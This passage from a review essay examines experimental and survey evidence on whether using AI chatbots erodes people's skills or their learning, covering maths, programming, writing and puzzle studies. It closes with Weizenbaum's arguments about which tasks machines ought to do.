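| 1. Fractions | AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test first | AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3. Reading | AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a cutoff that people with AI could easily pass because GPT-5 supplied the answers. This cutoff and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost far more of its weakest members.

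Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second experiment by using the initial test to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Both differences were clearer in the reading experiment, though it was the smallest of the three.

In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower score, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Since neither group used AI, the people who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions, or more determined, from the start. The people who asked for answers may have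 been weaker from the start in ways that three very easy opening problems didn't reveal.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. The help may not have caused this, because people who found the puzzles hard also had more reason to request it.

### Lost skill or lost motivation?

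People don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes, so those who had used AI must have done worse for some other reason. There are at least two possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the group working without AI had just practised. They had done 11 or 12 problems by hand and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, which gave an advantage to anyone who had worked it out. Part of the gap may therefore come from that group's improvement. Trattner points out that doing worse than people who practised doesn't show that someone's own skills declined.

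The other possible explanation is lower motivation. People who had used AI skipped problems more often, and skipping carried no penalty. Skipping can't explain the whole gap, because their success rate on the problems they attempted was also 4 to 12 points lower. But people who have lost interest also make careless attempts, so this difference may not reflect ability either.

Two changes to the experiment would help settle the matter. Paying people for each correct answer on the final problems would show whether they could still solve them when they had a reason to try. Testing them again the next day would show whether the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and acknowledge that they don't know whether it lasts even a few hours.

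A temporary loss of motivation could still matter if it happened every day. Someone who gives up sooner gets less practice, and after enough months the skill itself might decline. Reiman's *Digital media may reshape people's willingness to invest cognitive effort* summarises a similar idea about social media and other digital media, proposed by Wisnu Wiradhany, Douglas Parry and Jaan Aru. They suggest that constant easy rewards make mental effort feel less worthwhile without reducing people's ability to concentrate. This might explain why short laboratory tests, in which people pay attention because somebody asked them to, find so little harm. The idea is still a hypothesis, which the researchers are asking others to test.

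### Surveys and brain recordings

Much of the public discussion relies on weaker evidence. Michael Gerlich's *AI tools in society* (2025) found that people who used AI tools more tended to do worse on measures of critical thinking and to offload more of their thinking. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* accepts that such studies link AI use with weaker critical thinking, but says they don't establish a decline. A decline means the same person used to do better, which a study that measures everyone once can't detect.

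*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who used AI more said they reflected less on their work, thought less critically and cared less about understanding why things are true. The link with reflection was strong, as a student one standard deviation above average in AI use reported about two-thirds of a standard deviation less reflection. Students with more AI experience showed the same pattern, so experience didn't seem to protect them.

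The students described their own habits in a questionnaire that took less than ten minutes, and nobody tested their thinking. Someone who has started using AI a lot might also judge their own habits more harshly.

As with the PISA scores, the correlation doesn't show which way the effect runs, because students who never liked puzzling over their coursework may be the most eager to hand it to a chatbot. Choudhuri and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how strongly AI use affects thinking habits, but it assumes the effect runs in that direction rather than testing whether it does.

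The researchers say they found associations, not causes. They also propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over their thinking to AI, get worse at thinking, and so hand over more. If that is right, part of the correlation comes from weaker thinkers turning to AI, and the figure for reflection overstates AI's effect.

In *Your brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the MIT essay study of 54 people from the previous section, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they wrote. According to Choudhuri and colleagues' summary, the ChatGPT group showed less activity in brain networks associated with creativity and control, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

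That is roughly what one would expect of people who did less of the writing, and it isn't evidence that they lost any ability. Testing for lost ability requires taking the tool away, and only 18 people returned for the session in which the ChatGPT group had to write unaided and the group without tools got ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. The study supports the claim that people think less while a chatbot writes for them, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can still think afterwards.

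### Did earlier technology do lasting damage?

People worried about phones and search engines long before chatbots. In 2021, Lorenzo Cecutti, Anthony Chemero and Spike Lee reviewed the evidence in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found no clear sign of lasting harm to people's mental abilities, according to Nautilus' *Reports of a Baleful Internet Are Greatly Exaggerated*.

In *No, technology doesn't make us less intelligent*, Lee and Cecutti (2021) discuss a well-known experiment in which people remembered facts better when they expected a computer to erase the facts than when they expected it to save them. Their memories therefore worked when they needed them, though many readers took the experiment to mean that computers damage memory. Lee and Cecutti also suspect that phones distract people from laboratory tasks partly because the tasks are boring.

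This reply works well for an hour-long experiment but is less reassuring about a skill that nobody uses for ten years. A lack of clear evidence of harm also isn't evidence that there was none. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, told Scientific American that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way.

The evidence on ageing is more encouraging. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, combined studies of the first generation to use computers and smartphones, who are now reaching the age when dementia becomes common. Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn't Driving Dementia in Older Adults* reports that using the technology hadn't put them at greater risk of cognitive decline. This counts against the more dramatic predictions of harm, but it doesn't show that computers protect anyone, because healthier people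 may find it easier to keep using them.

Generative AI could differ from earlier tools because it can do the reasoning as well as store facts. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, examined more than 500 studies and found that research on older technology mostly describes disruptions to how people allocate mental resources. They say early findings on generative AI point to an erosion of higher-order thinking, but they call it "hypothesized".

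Few studies have followed AI users for longer than a single session, and those that have are hard to interpret. Trattner describes a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true, with help from an AI. Over the four weeks, their accuracy before getting help each week didn't detectably change, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI fell. The experiment had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the AI caused the decline or people were getting tired of the task. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect, good or bad, after it was taken away.

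*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves, and the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. The paper describes "skill erosion", but its evidence is people's self-reported confidence in solving problems and checking answers. Lower confidence could mean that they had lost skills or that they had become more realistic about their abilities.

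The clearest case of people losing skills after long disuse comes from older software that didn't use AI. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported on a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so nobody has been able to follow its users for a decade.

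## Does AI help or hinder people who are still learning?

The accountants who forgot parts of their job had once learned them, but someone who uses AI from the first lesson may never learn the skills. However, beginners also have the most to gain from a patient explanation, which a chatbot can give at any hour.

### Easy practice and lasting learning

In 2007 Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor published an experiment in which college students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised on one kind of solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, while those who did the problems in mixed order got 60% right. On a test a week later, the first group got 20% right and the mixed-order group got 63%.

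A student who has just done three wedge problems doesn't have to think about which formula to use for the fourth. Mixed problems slow students down because they have to choose a formula each time, as they must on the test. Memory works similarly. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke reported that students who read a passage twice recalled more of it five minutes later than students who read it once and then wrote down what they remembered. After a week, the students who had only read it recalled 42%, while those who had practised recall remembered 56%.

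The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties". In a 2015 review, Nicholas Soderstrom and Bjork discussed the difference between performance, which is how well someone does during practice, and learning, which is a lasting change in what they know or can do. *The generative paradox* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) adds that people who have learned something can use it in new situations without help. It mentions a study in which AI helped undergraduates write better feedback on each other's work, but the improvement shrank once they lost access to the AI.

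An AI that makes practice easier could raise practice scores while reducing learning. But some difficulties only waste time. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners learned algebra faster by studying worked solutions than by solving every problem themselves. Struggling helps when it makes people do the thinking they will need later, and someone who has no idea how to start may not be doing any of that thinking.

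### Metacognitive laziness

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning how to study, noticing that a paragraph made no sense, or judging whether an essay is finished. Metacognitive laziness is the tendency to leave this work to AI instead of keeping track of one's own learning. It differs from cognitive surrender, which is accepting an answer without scrutinising it.

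The term comes from *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, a 2025 paper by Yizhou Fan and colleagues in the British Journal of Educational Technology. They had 117 university students write and revise an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a set of writing tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or how well they applied it elsewhere.

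Fan and colleagues inferred the laziness from on-screen records, which showed students in the ChatGPT group going back to the chatbot instead of checking their own work, as other students did. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the ChatGPT group didn't measurably learn less than the others. They performed better without learning more, so the study isn't evidence of actual harm.

### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

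The Turkish experiment that Open Forum describes did find harm. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at one high school for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam without devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

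The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full answer. The scores below are out of 100, and those for the AI groups are adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

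| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% in relative terms. The exam loss was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and largely removed the harm to exam scores, but the students who used it learned no more than those with a textbook.

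GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when students asked "What is the answer?", their most common message. Students might have learned wrong methods from it, or they might have copied answers without learning a method. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, presents evidence for copying. Faulty reasoning from GPT-4 lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, though students who read the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more often.

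Chatbots now rarely make mistakes in school maths, so it matters whether an accurate one would have done the same harm. In the same analysis, GPT Base lowered exam scores by an estimated 3.5 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right, with a margin of error of about 5 points. An accurate chatbot may therefore do as much harm, less or none. The comparison with GPT Tutor doesn't resolve this, because GPT Tutor both had the right answers and withheld them from students.

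Practice scores counted towards final grades, so students had a good reason to copy. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment didn't measure what students remembered a week later. Rohrer and Taylor's results suggest that the gap might have grown, but later lessons might also have closed it.

The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

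### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether something similar happens to adults at work. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

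The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which took up much of the time they could have saved. Scores differed most on finding errors in code, and the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

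Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports results for six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
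| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the other rows averaged about 69%, close to the average for people without AI. But as in the fraction experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling from the start.

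The overall gap of 17 percentage points is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the AI. However, they encouraged people to work as fast as possible, while also telling them there would be a quiz. A company that wants its new engineers to learn might give them different instructions.

### Puzzles with a price on help

Researchers can also test the effects of AI help by charging points for it and setting the amount at random. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle study from the last section, did this with 124 adults, who had to put six objects in the right order using a list of clues. In the middle phase, some could give up a small part of their points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. The AI was always right but never explained why the object belonged there.

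People who paid the lower price asked for help about twice as often as those who paid the higher price. Between the first and last phases, people with no AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive AI by 1.66, and people with cheap AI by 1.32. The difference between cheap AI and no AI was too small to rule out chance, though the order of the three groups is what one would expect if help reduced learning. In the final phase, when nobody had help, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had AI.

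*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* also reports that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this and for people's initial ability, the number of requests made no difference. Someone who asks for help often but works alone first may lose little, but this is uncertain because people again chose for themselves how long to work alone.

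### Homework before and after ChatGPT

Experiments can't show what students do unsupervised at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which drew the conclusion about cognitive surrender "at population scale", uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compares two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back, but a graph problem requires them to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students had simply become faster or lazier, the time they spent on both kinds should have fallen.

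After ChatGPT's release, students got faster only at word problems. Over nearly three years, the time spent on them relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students. It didn't detectably change among fifth graders. In a separate set of placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. These results are hard to explain unless students were using AI.

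The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers on supervised placement tests, where the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have solved 60% of the word problems, this means they solved about 53%. The fall in the odds could plausibly be as small as 2% or as large as 44%.

On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The researchers argue that only AI could lower scores in one setting while raising them in the other. But students could have used AI on the unsupervised tests while their ability to solve word problems declined for some other reason, such as weaker reading after the pandemic. The test data begin in mid-2020, so they include no ordinary school years before ChatGPT for comparison.

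The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI, and the students who rushed their practice weren't necessarily the same students who took the placement tests. Four of the paper's authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Another author, Sina Rismanchian, worries in FutureEd that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything". The paper's method can't test that because it depends on similar tasks that AI can't easily do.

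### Students who learned more with a chatbot

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an unrestricted chatbot helped students learn, although the results so far could suggest the opposite. The study involved 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont, who each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and those students had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without AI.

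Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. This is a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, both without AI. They still scored 5.1 points higher on the test, which is also 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less. Their essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question than those of students who had never been allowed AI, but the gain in overall quality was small enough to be due to chance.

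Both groups studied for about the same length of time, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching, and enjoyed the task more. But students in the AI group were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. Cheating is a much less likely explanation for the group's lead a week later.

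They also compared students who used ChatGPT mainly to explain things with students who had it do the work. The table shows how far each group was ahead of the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Used AI to explain | Used AI to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay, same day | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay, a week later | 0.22 | 0.02 |

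The essays clearly show the difference between performance and learning. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays that day but wrote no better than anyone else a week later. The test scores are less clear, because the students who automated the work also seem to have learned something about the topic, and the gap between the two groups is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. As with the programmers, students chose their own way of using AI.

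The gains were close to zero for the quarter of students with the lowest grades or admission test scores, so AI might widen the gap between weaker and stronger students. In Turkey, GPT-4 narrowed the spread of practice scores but didn't affect the spread of exam scores.

Unlike the Turkish students, the Middlebury students who had used AI judged its effect fairly accurately. They thought it had raised their score on the second test by about 4 points, while students who hadn't had it thought it would have raised theirs by 25 points.

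A later version of the paper mentions a study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work senior lawyers did afterward without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. If that result holds up, experienced people may sometimes learn more from AI output because they can see what is good about it.

### Better cover letters with less effort

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, tested whether saving effort necessarily reduces learning. The paper reports a Gallup survey of 2,637 American adults aged 18 to 28, in which 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% agreed that it makes people learn less.

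The main experiment had 2,238 participants, who first read a lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short and making it easy to scan. One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool, another rewrote it alone, and a third didn't practise. The tool instantly applied the five principles to any text people gave it. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI and with copying and pasting disabled.

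People who practised with AI typed only about a quarter as much during practice as those who practised alone. Yet their final letters were better by 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 on another test the next day. When independent readers compared pairs of letters, they chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, and letters by people who had practised alone 50% of the time. The next day, those who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised at all.

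In another experiment, with 2,997 people, practising with AI improved later letters more than searching Google for examples and tips. It also improved them more than personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, by 0.20 standard deviations. The benefit may come from seeing the AI's revised letter, because in a final experiment people who only looked at one improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

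People learned from the AI's examples. The gain is real, but it was easier to achieve than it may sound, because raters scored the letters on the five principles that the tool was built to apply. People who picked up its style were bound to score well. When readers judged which applicant to interview, people who had practised with AI did no better than those who had feedback from editors. Cover letters are also easier to learn from examples than equations are, because anyone can see that a good letter is short and uses bullet points, while the final answer to an equation doesn't show how to solve one.

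### Why do the results disagree?

The table compares the four randomised experiments with the clearest results. Effects are in standard deviations, relative to people who studied or practised without AI.

| Learners | What the AI gave them | What the test required | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, plain chatbot | Answers to maths problems, often wrong | Solving similar problems | Same session | −0.2 |
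| Turkish students, tutor version | Hints | Solving similar problems | Same session | 0 |
| Programmers | Code, corrections and explanations | Finding errors, reading code, concepts | Minutes later | −0.7 |
| Middlebury undergraduates | Explanations and draft essays | Facts and concepts | Same day and a week later | +0.3 both times |
| Cover-letter writers | A rewritten letter | Rewriting another letter | Minutes and a day later | +0.4 both times |

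The timing of the tests can't explain why some studies found harm and others found gains, because both appeared in immediate tests. At Middlebury and in the cover-letter experiment, the gains lasted until a later test. The experiments that found harm had no later test, so that harm might have been temporary.

Freedom to copy matters, but it isn't enough by itself to harm learning. The Middlebury students could have copied an entire essay, but they had nothing else to do for the 35 minutes, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. At home, a student who finishes early can do something else. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result shows how much students learn in a given amount of time, and doesn't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores.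 The losses were concentrated among students who did unusually well on their homework in unusually little time.

People seem to learn less when AI does the part they need to practise and its output doesn't show them how. In Turkey, GPT-4 solved the kinds of problem that came up in the exam. At Middlebury, ChatGPT mostly explained the topic or helped with the essay, while the tests covered the facts. With the cover letters, the AI did exactly what people later had to do alone, but they could learn from a rewritten letter because it showed the skill that went into it.

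That explanation fits these experiments, but it is easy to find a pattern in four results after seeing them. It also doesn't mean a chatbot should always give hints. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students, those whose feedback immediately gave the right answer with an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. The students given hints felt more encouraged and put in more mental effort. Perhaps an answer works like one of Sweller and Cooper's worked examples only when it comes with an explanation.

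The design of the whole lesson may matter more than whether it includes hints. *The generative paradox* cites a study by Kestin and colleagues in which a carefully designed AI tutor produced large learning gains in undergraduate physics. The study compared the tutor with an active learning class, where students solve and discuss problems, which is already a good method of teaching.

Combining more studies hasn't resolved the disagreement. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 11 results from programming courses and finds an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Some of those studies let students use AI during the test, so their results partly reflect the AI's abilities. Contractor and Reyes combine their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and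 find an average gain of 0.18. The individual results range from clear losses to clear gains, so the average isn't much help in choosing how to use AI.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that neither the subject, the type of task, the length of the course nor the version of the AI model significantly explained the differences between studies. These are broad categories, and two students in the same course can use the same model very differently.

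### What the Stanford review concluded

The most careful survey of this research is Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November. By the end of June 2026, the team had collected 1,686 papers relevant to AI in schools, but only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Most of the papers were other kinds of work, such as descriptive studies, but many experiments also fell short. The latest batch of 868 papers included 201 experiments or close substitutes, of which 32 met the standard.

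In their review, Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems to help students more when it explains unfamiliar material than when it does their work for them, although neither use helps reliably. Several studies found that AI tutors and hints were no better than ordinary teaching materials. The review also covers the Turkish, Middlebury and ALEKS studies, so its agreement with them doesn't independently confirm their findings.

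Some of the other studies show that good performance can hide a lack of learning. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. American students did better on programming tasks with an AI coding assistant than with a human partner, but the advantage disappeared when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later. In several studies, students enjoyed working with AI or found it less tiring but learned no more, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a tool teaches them anything.

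Rules for using AI that seem sensible have also had mixed results. Requiring college students to attempt a task before using AI produced no significant benefit. In Spain, university students whose access to AI depended on their performance scored higher in reading than students with unlimited access, but not significantly higher than students with no access. American middle school students who got an AI tutor on a maths platform improved on the material they had practised only if they also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a requirement that makes being told one answer less useful.

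Walker and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their review. Most of the papers are preprints, and an AI model did the first round of screening, so it may have rejected good studies before any person saw them. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and only five of those on students' use of AI took place in American schools, so the evidence is thinnest for children.

The review also found no evidence on whether AI improves learning in the long term, although some gains lasted from three days to a week. A five-month study of 770 Taiwanese high school students learning Python found that adapting the order of practice problems to each student raised scores on a final test taken without AI. But all the students had the same AI tutor, so the study couldn't show whether they would have learned more without AI.

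## If a machine can do a task, should it?

The experiments in the last section are based on the assumption that the ability to work without AI is worth having. But if a chatbot can solve an equation and will still be available next year, a student may reasonably ask why anyone should learn to solve it.

The usual argument is that a machine should do a task if it can do it as well as a person. This depends on two further premises. The first is that the machine is cheaper or faster, since equal output is no reason to prefer it. This is usually true. The second is that the task's only value lies in its output. People rarely state this premise, perhaps because it is so often correct, as with sorting post, where nobody cares who did it as long as the post arrives.

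When the premise is false, the argument fails. That doesn't prove that a person should do the task, because the savings may be worth more than what is lost. But someone has to work out what would be lost, and knowing that a machine can produce the output doesn't help with that.

### What the output leaves out

Doing a task can build an ability. In Times Higher Education's *Are students outsourcing the wrong tasks to AI?* (2025), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski gives the example of debugging code. Someone who just wants a working personal website can let AI fix the errors, but a computer science student who works through them learns to reason carefully and pay attention to detail, and the working program is almost a by-product. Grzankowski thinks a philosophy student might gain the same habits from learning to code. This is less certain, because in 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested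 thousands of high school students and found that their choice of subjects made little difference to how much their general reasoning improved.

Sometimes people value doing a task for its own sake. In No More Marking's *What is the point of learning to write*, Daisy Christodoulou points out that ancient Greek cities needed long-distance runners to carry messages. Nobody needs them now, yet more people run the London Marathon each year than ever worked as messengers. They enter the race to run it, so taking a taxi round the course would defeat the purpose, even though it would be faster. The effort can also matter to somebody else. A chatbot may write a better letter of condolence than a grieving widow's friend can, but she wants to know that her friend spent time thinking about her husband.

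Someone may also need the skill to check the machine. If AI translates a hospital's discharge instructions from English into Vietnamese, a patient who reads only Vietnamese can't tell that "twice a day" has become "every two days", and neither can a nurse who reads only English. The hospital needs someone who reads both languages, though not every nurse has to learn Vietnamese. Where a computer can do the checking, as with proofs in Lean, people may not need the skill.

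Finally, someone may have to answer for the decision. Suppose a program recommends prison sentences as fair as a good judge's. If a judge decides the sentence, the convicted person can demand the judge's reasons and appeal against them, and the public can hold the judge to account for a pattern of bad sentences. A judge could use the program and keep that responsibility, but it would be in name only unless the judge was ready to disagree with the program.

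### Weizenbaum's questions

Responsibility was one of Joseph Weizenbaum's main concerns in the decade after ELIZA. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) complained that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. They asked the technical question, "will it work?", where an ordinary person would ask "is it good?"

Weizenbaum was thinking of systems such as the programs that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams built them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. Nobody understood a whole program, so nobody could explain why it had selected a target, and officials could act on its results without feeling responsible for them. Weizenbaum accepted some programs that outperformed people. Mathlab encoded more applied mathematics than many mathematicians knew, but it was based on explicit theories,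 so a user who doubted a result could dispute the theory behind it.

A modern chatbot falls between the two. It gives reasons that a user can dispute, but nobody can trace exactly how it produced them.

Apart from the question of responsibility, Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) rejected any project to replace a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* quotes the book's contrast between an autopilot and a program that interviews psychiatric patients. Weizenbaum thought both were technically possible but only the autopilot was clearly an appropriate use of a machine.

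By 1985 the argument had extended to schools. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for MIT's student newspaper, Diana ben-Aaron (1985) asked Weizenbaum what role computers should have in education. He replied that the question was upside down and called the computer "a solution looking for a problem". He said people should first decide what education is supposed to accomplish, then find the most urgent problems, and only then ask whether a computer suits any of them. His own first priority was for students to express themselves clearly in speech and writing.

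Weizenbaum added that even if computers raised reading scores, people should still ask why Johnny can't read. Johnny might be hungry, or in a class too large to teach him properly, and a room full of computers would let the adults feel they had done something. Weizenbaum had seen something similar in banking, where an early computer system he helped design let banks handle a flood of cheques without changing how they were organised.

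This is a good reason to keep looking for the cause after the machine has helped, but not to refuse the help, since a hungry child is still better off being able to read.

### "Ought not" and "cannot"

Weizenbaum also made claims about what computers could not do. One was that nobody could find a general way to get computers to understand language, because people understand words only in context. Chatbots now hold conversations on almost any subject, so this claim has failed as a prediction about performance. A defender could say that chatbots perform without understanding, a distinction Weizenbaum drew in 1972. Other claims are harder to test, such as the claim that people know some things only because they have human bodies.

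If the case against giving computers certain tasks depended on these claims, it would get weaker with every new model. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reads the book in roughly this way and reduces it to three steps:

- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems.
- Therefore it is wrong to have computers do tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

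On this reading, a computer that fully understood human problems would remove the objection. Parts of the book support this reading. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, quotes Weizenbaum as saying that since nobody can now make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Because he says "now" both times, the argument would no longer apply if computers became wise.

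But Weizenbaum also made an argument that doesn't go out of date. A passage in *The Limits of Computation* concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, took the book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*, saying he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he accepted McCarthy's other summary, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

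We can tell the two kinds of argument apart by imagining a machine that never makes a mistake. Such a machine would remove the worry that a computer judge would be unwise, but not the worry that no one would be answerable for the sentence, and the widow would still be disappointed to learn who wrote the letter.

An objection can pass this test and still be wrong, or be right but too weak to matter. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders while doing harm, and feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could test that prediction without settling what computers understand. If it proved false, much of this objection would fail. A defendant facing ten years in prison might well prefer a correct sentence from a machine to a mistaken one from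 a judge who could explain it.

Buchanan also complained that Weizenbaum's limits were too subjective. Weizenbaum told readers to refuse when their "inner voice" said an act was wrong, but other people can't inspect that voice. Impersonal treatment isn't always bad either, since a fair election depends on counting votes anonymously. Buchanan, who had helped develop the chemistry program Dendral, preferred to ask whether the people using a program understood the basis for its decisions and were willing to override it. This standard is useful, but most chatbot users would find it hard to meet.

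*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) tries to set a clearer limit. It starts from the intuition that using a pocket calculator is fine, but having a language model write one's first academic essay or choose whom to date is not. To explain this, it proposes that people should keep the skills that make them autonomous, including making informed decisions about their own lives and taking part in democracy. These reasons would still apply if AI were better at both. The paper also lists capacities that AI supposedly can't simulate, such as moral cognition. This takes the same risk Weizenbaum did, because somebody may build a system that simulates them rather well.

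### The case for automation

People who want humans to keep doing a task often consider what they would lose by giving it up but overlook what else they could do with the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, education professor David Pagni estimated that a class might spend six weeks of a school year on one basic operation. Cutting back on long division could free four of those weeks for logic, reasoning or statistics.

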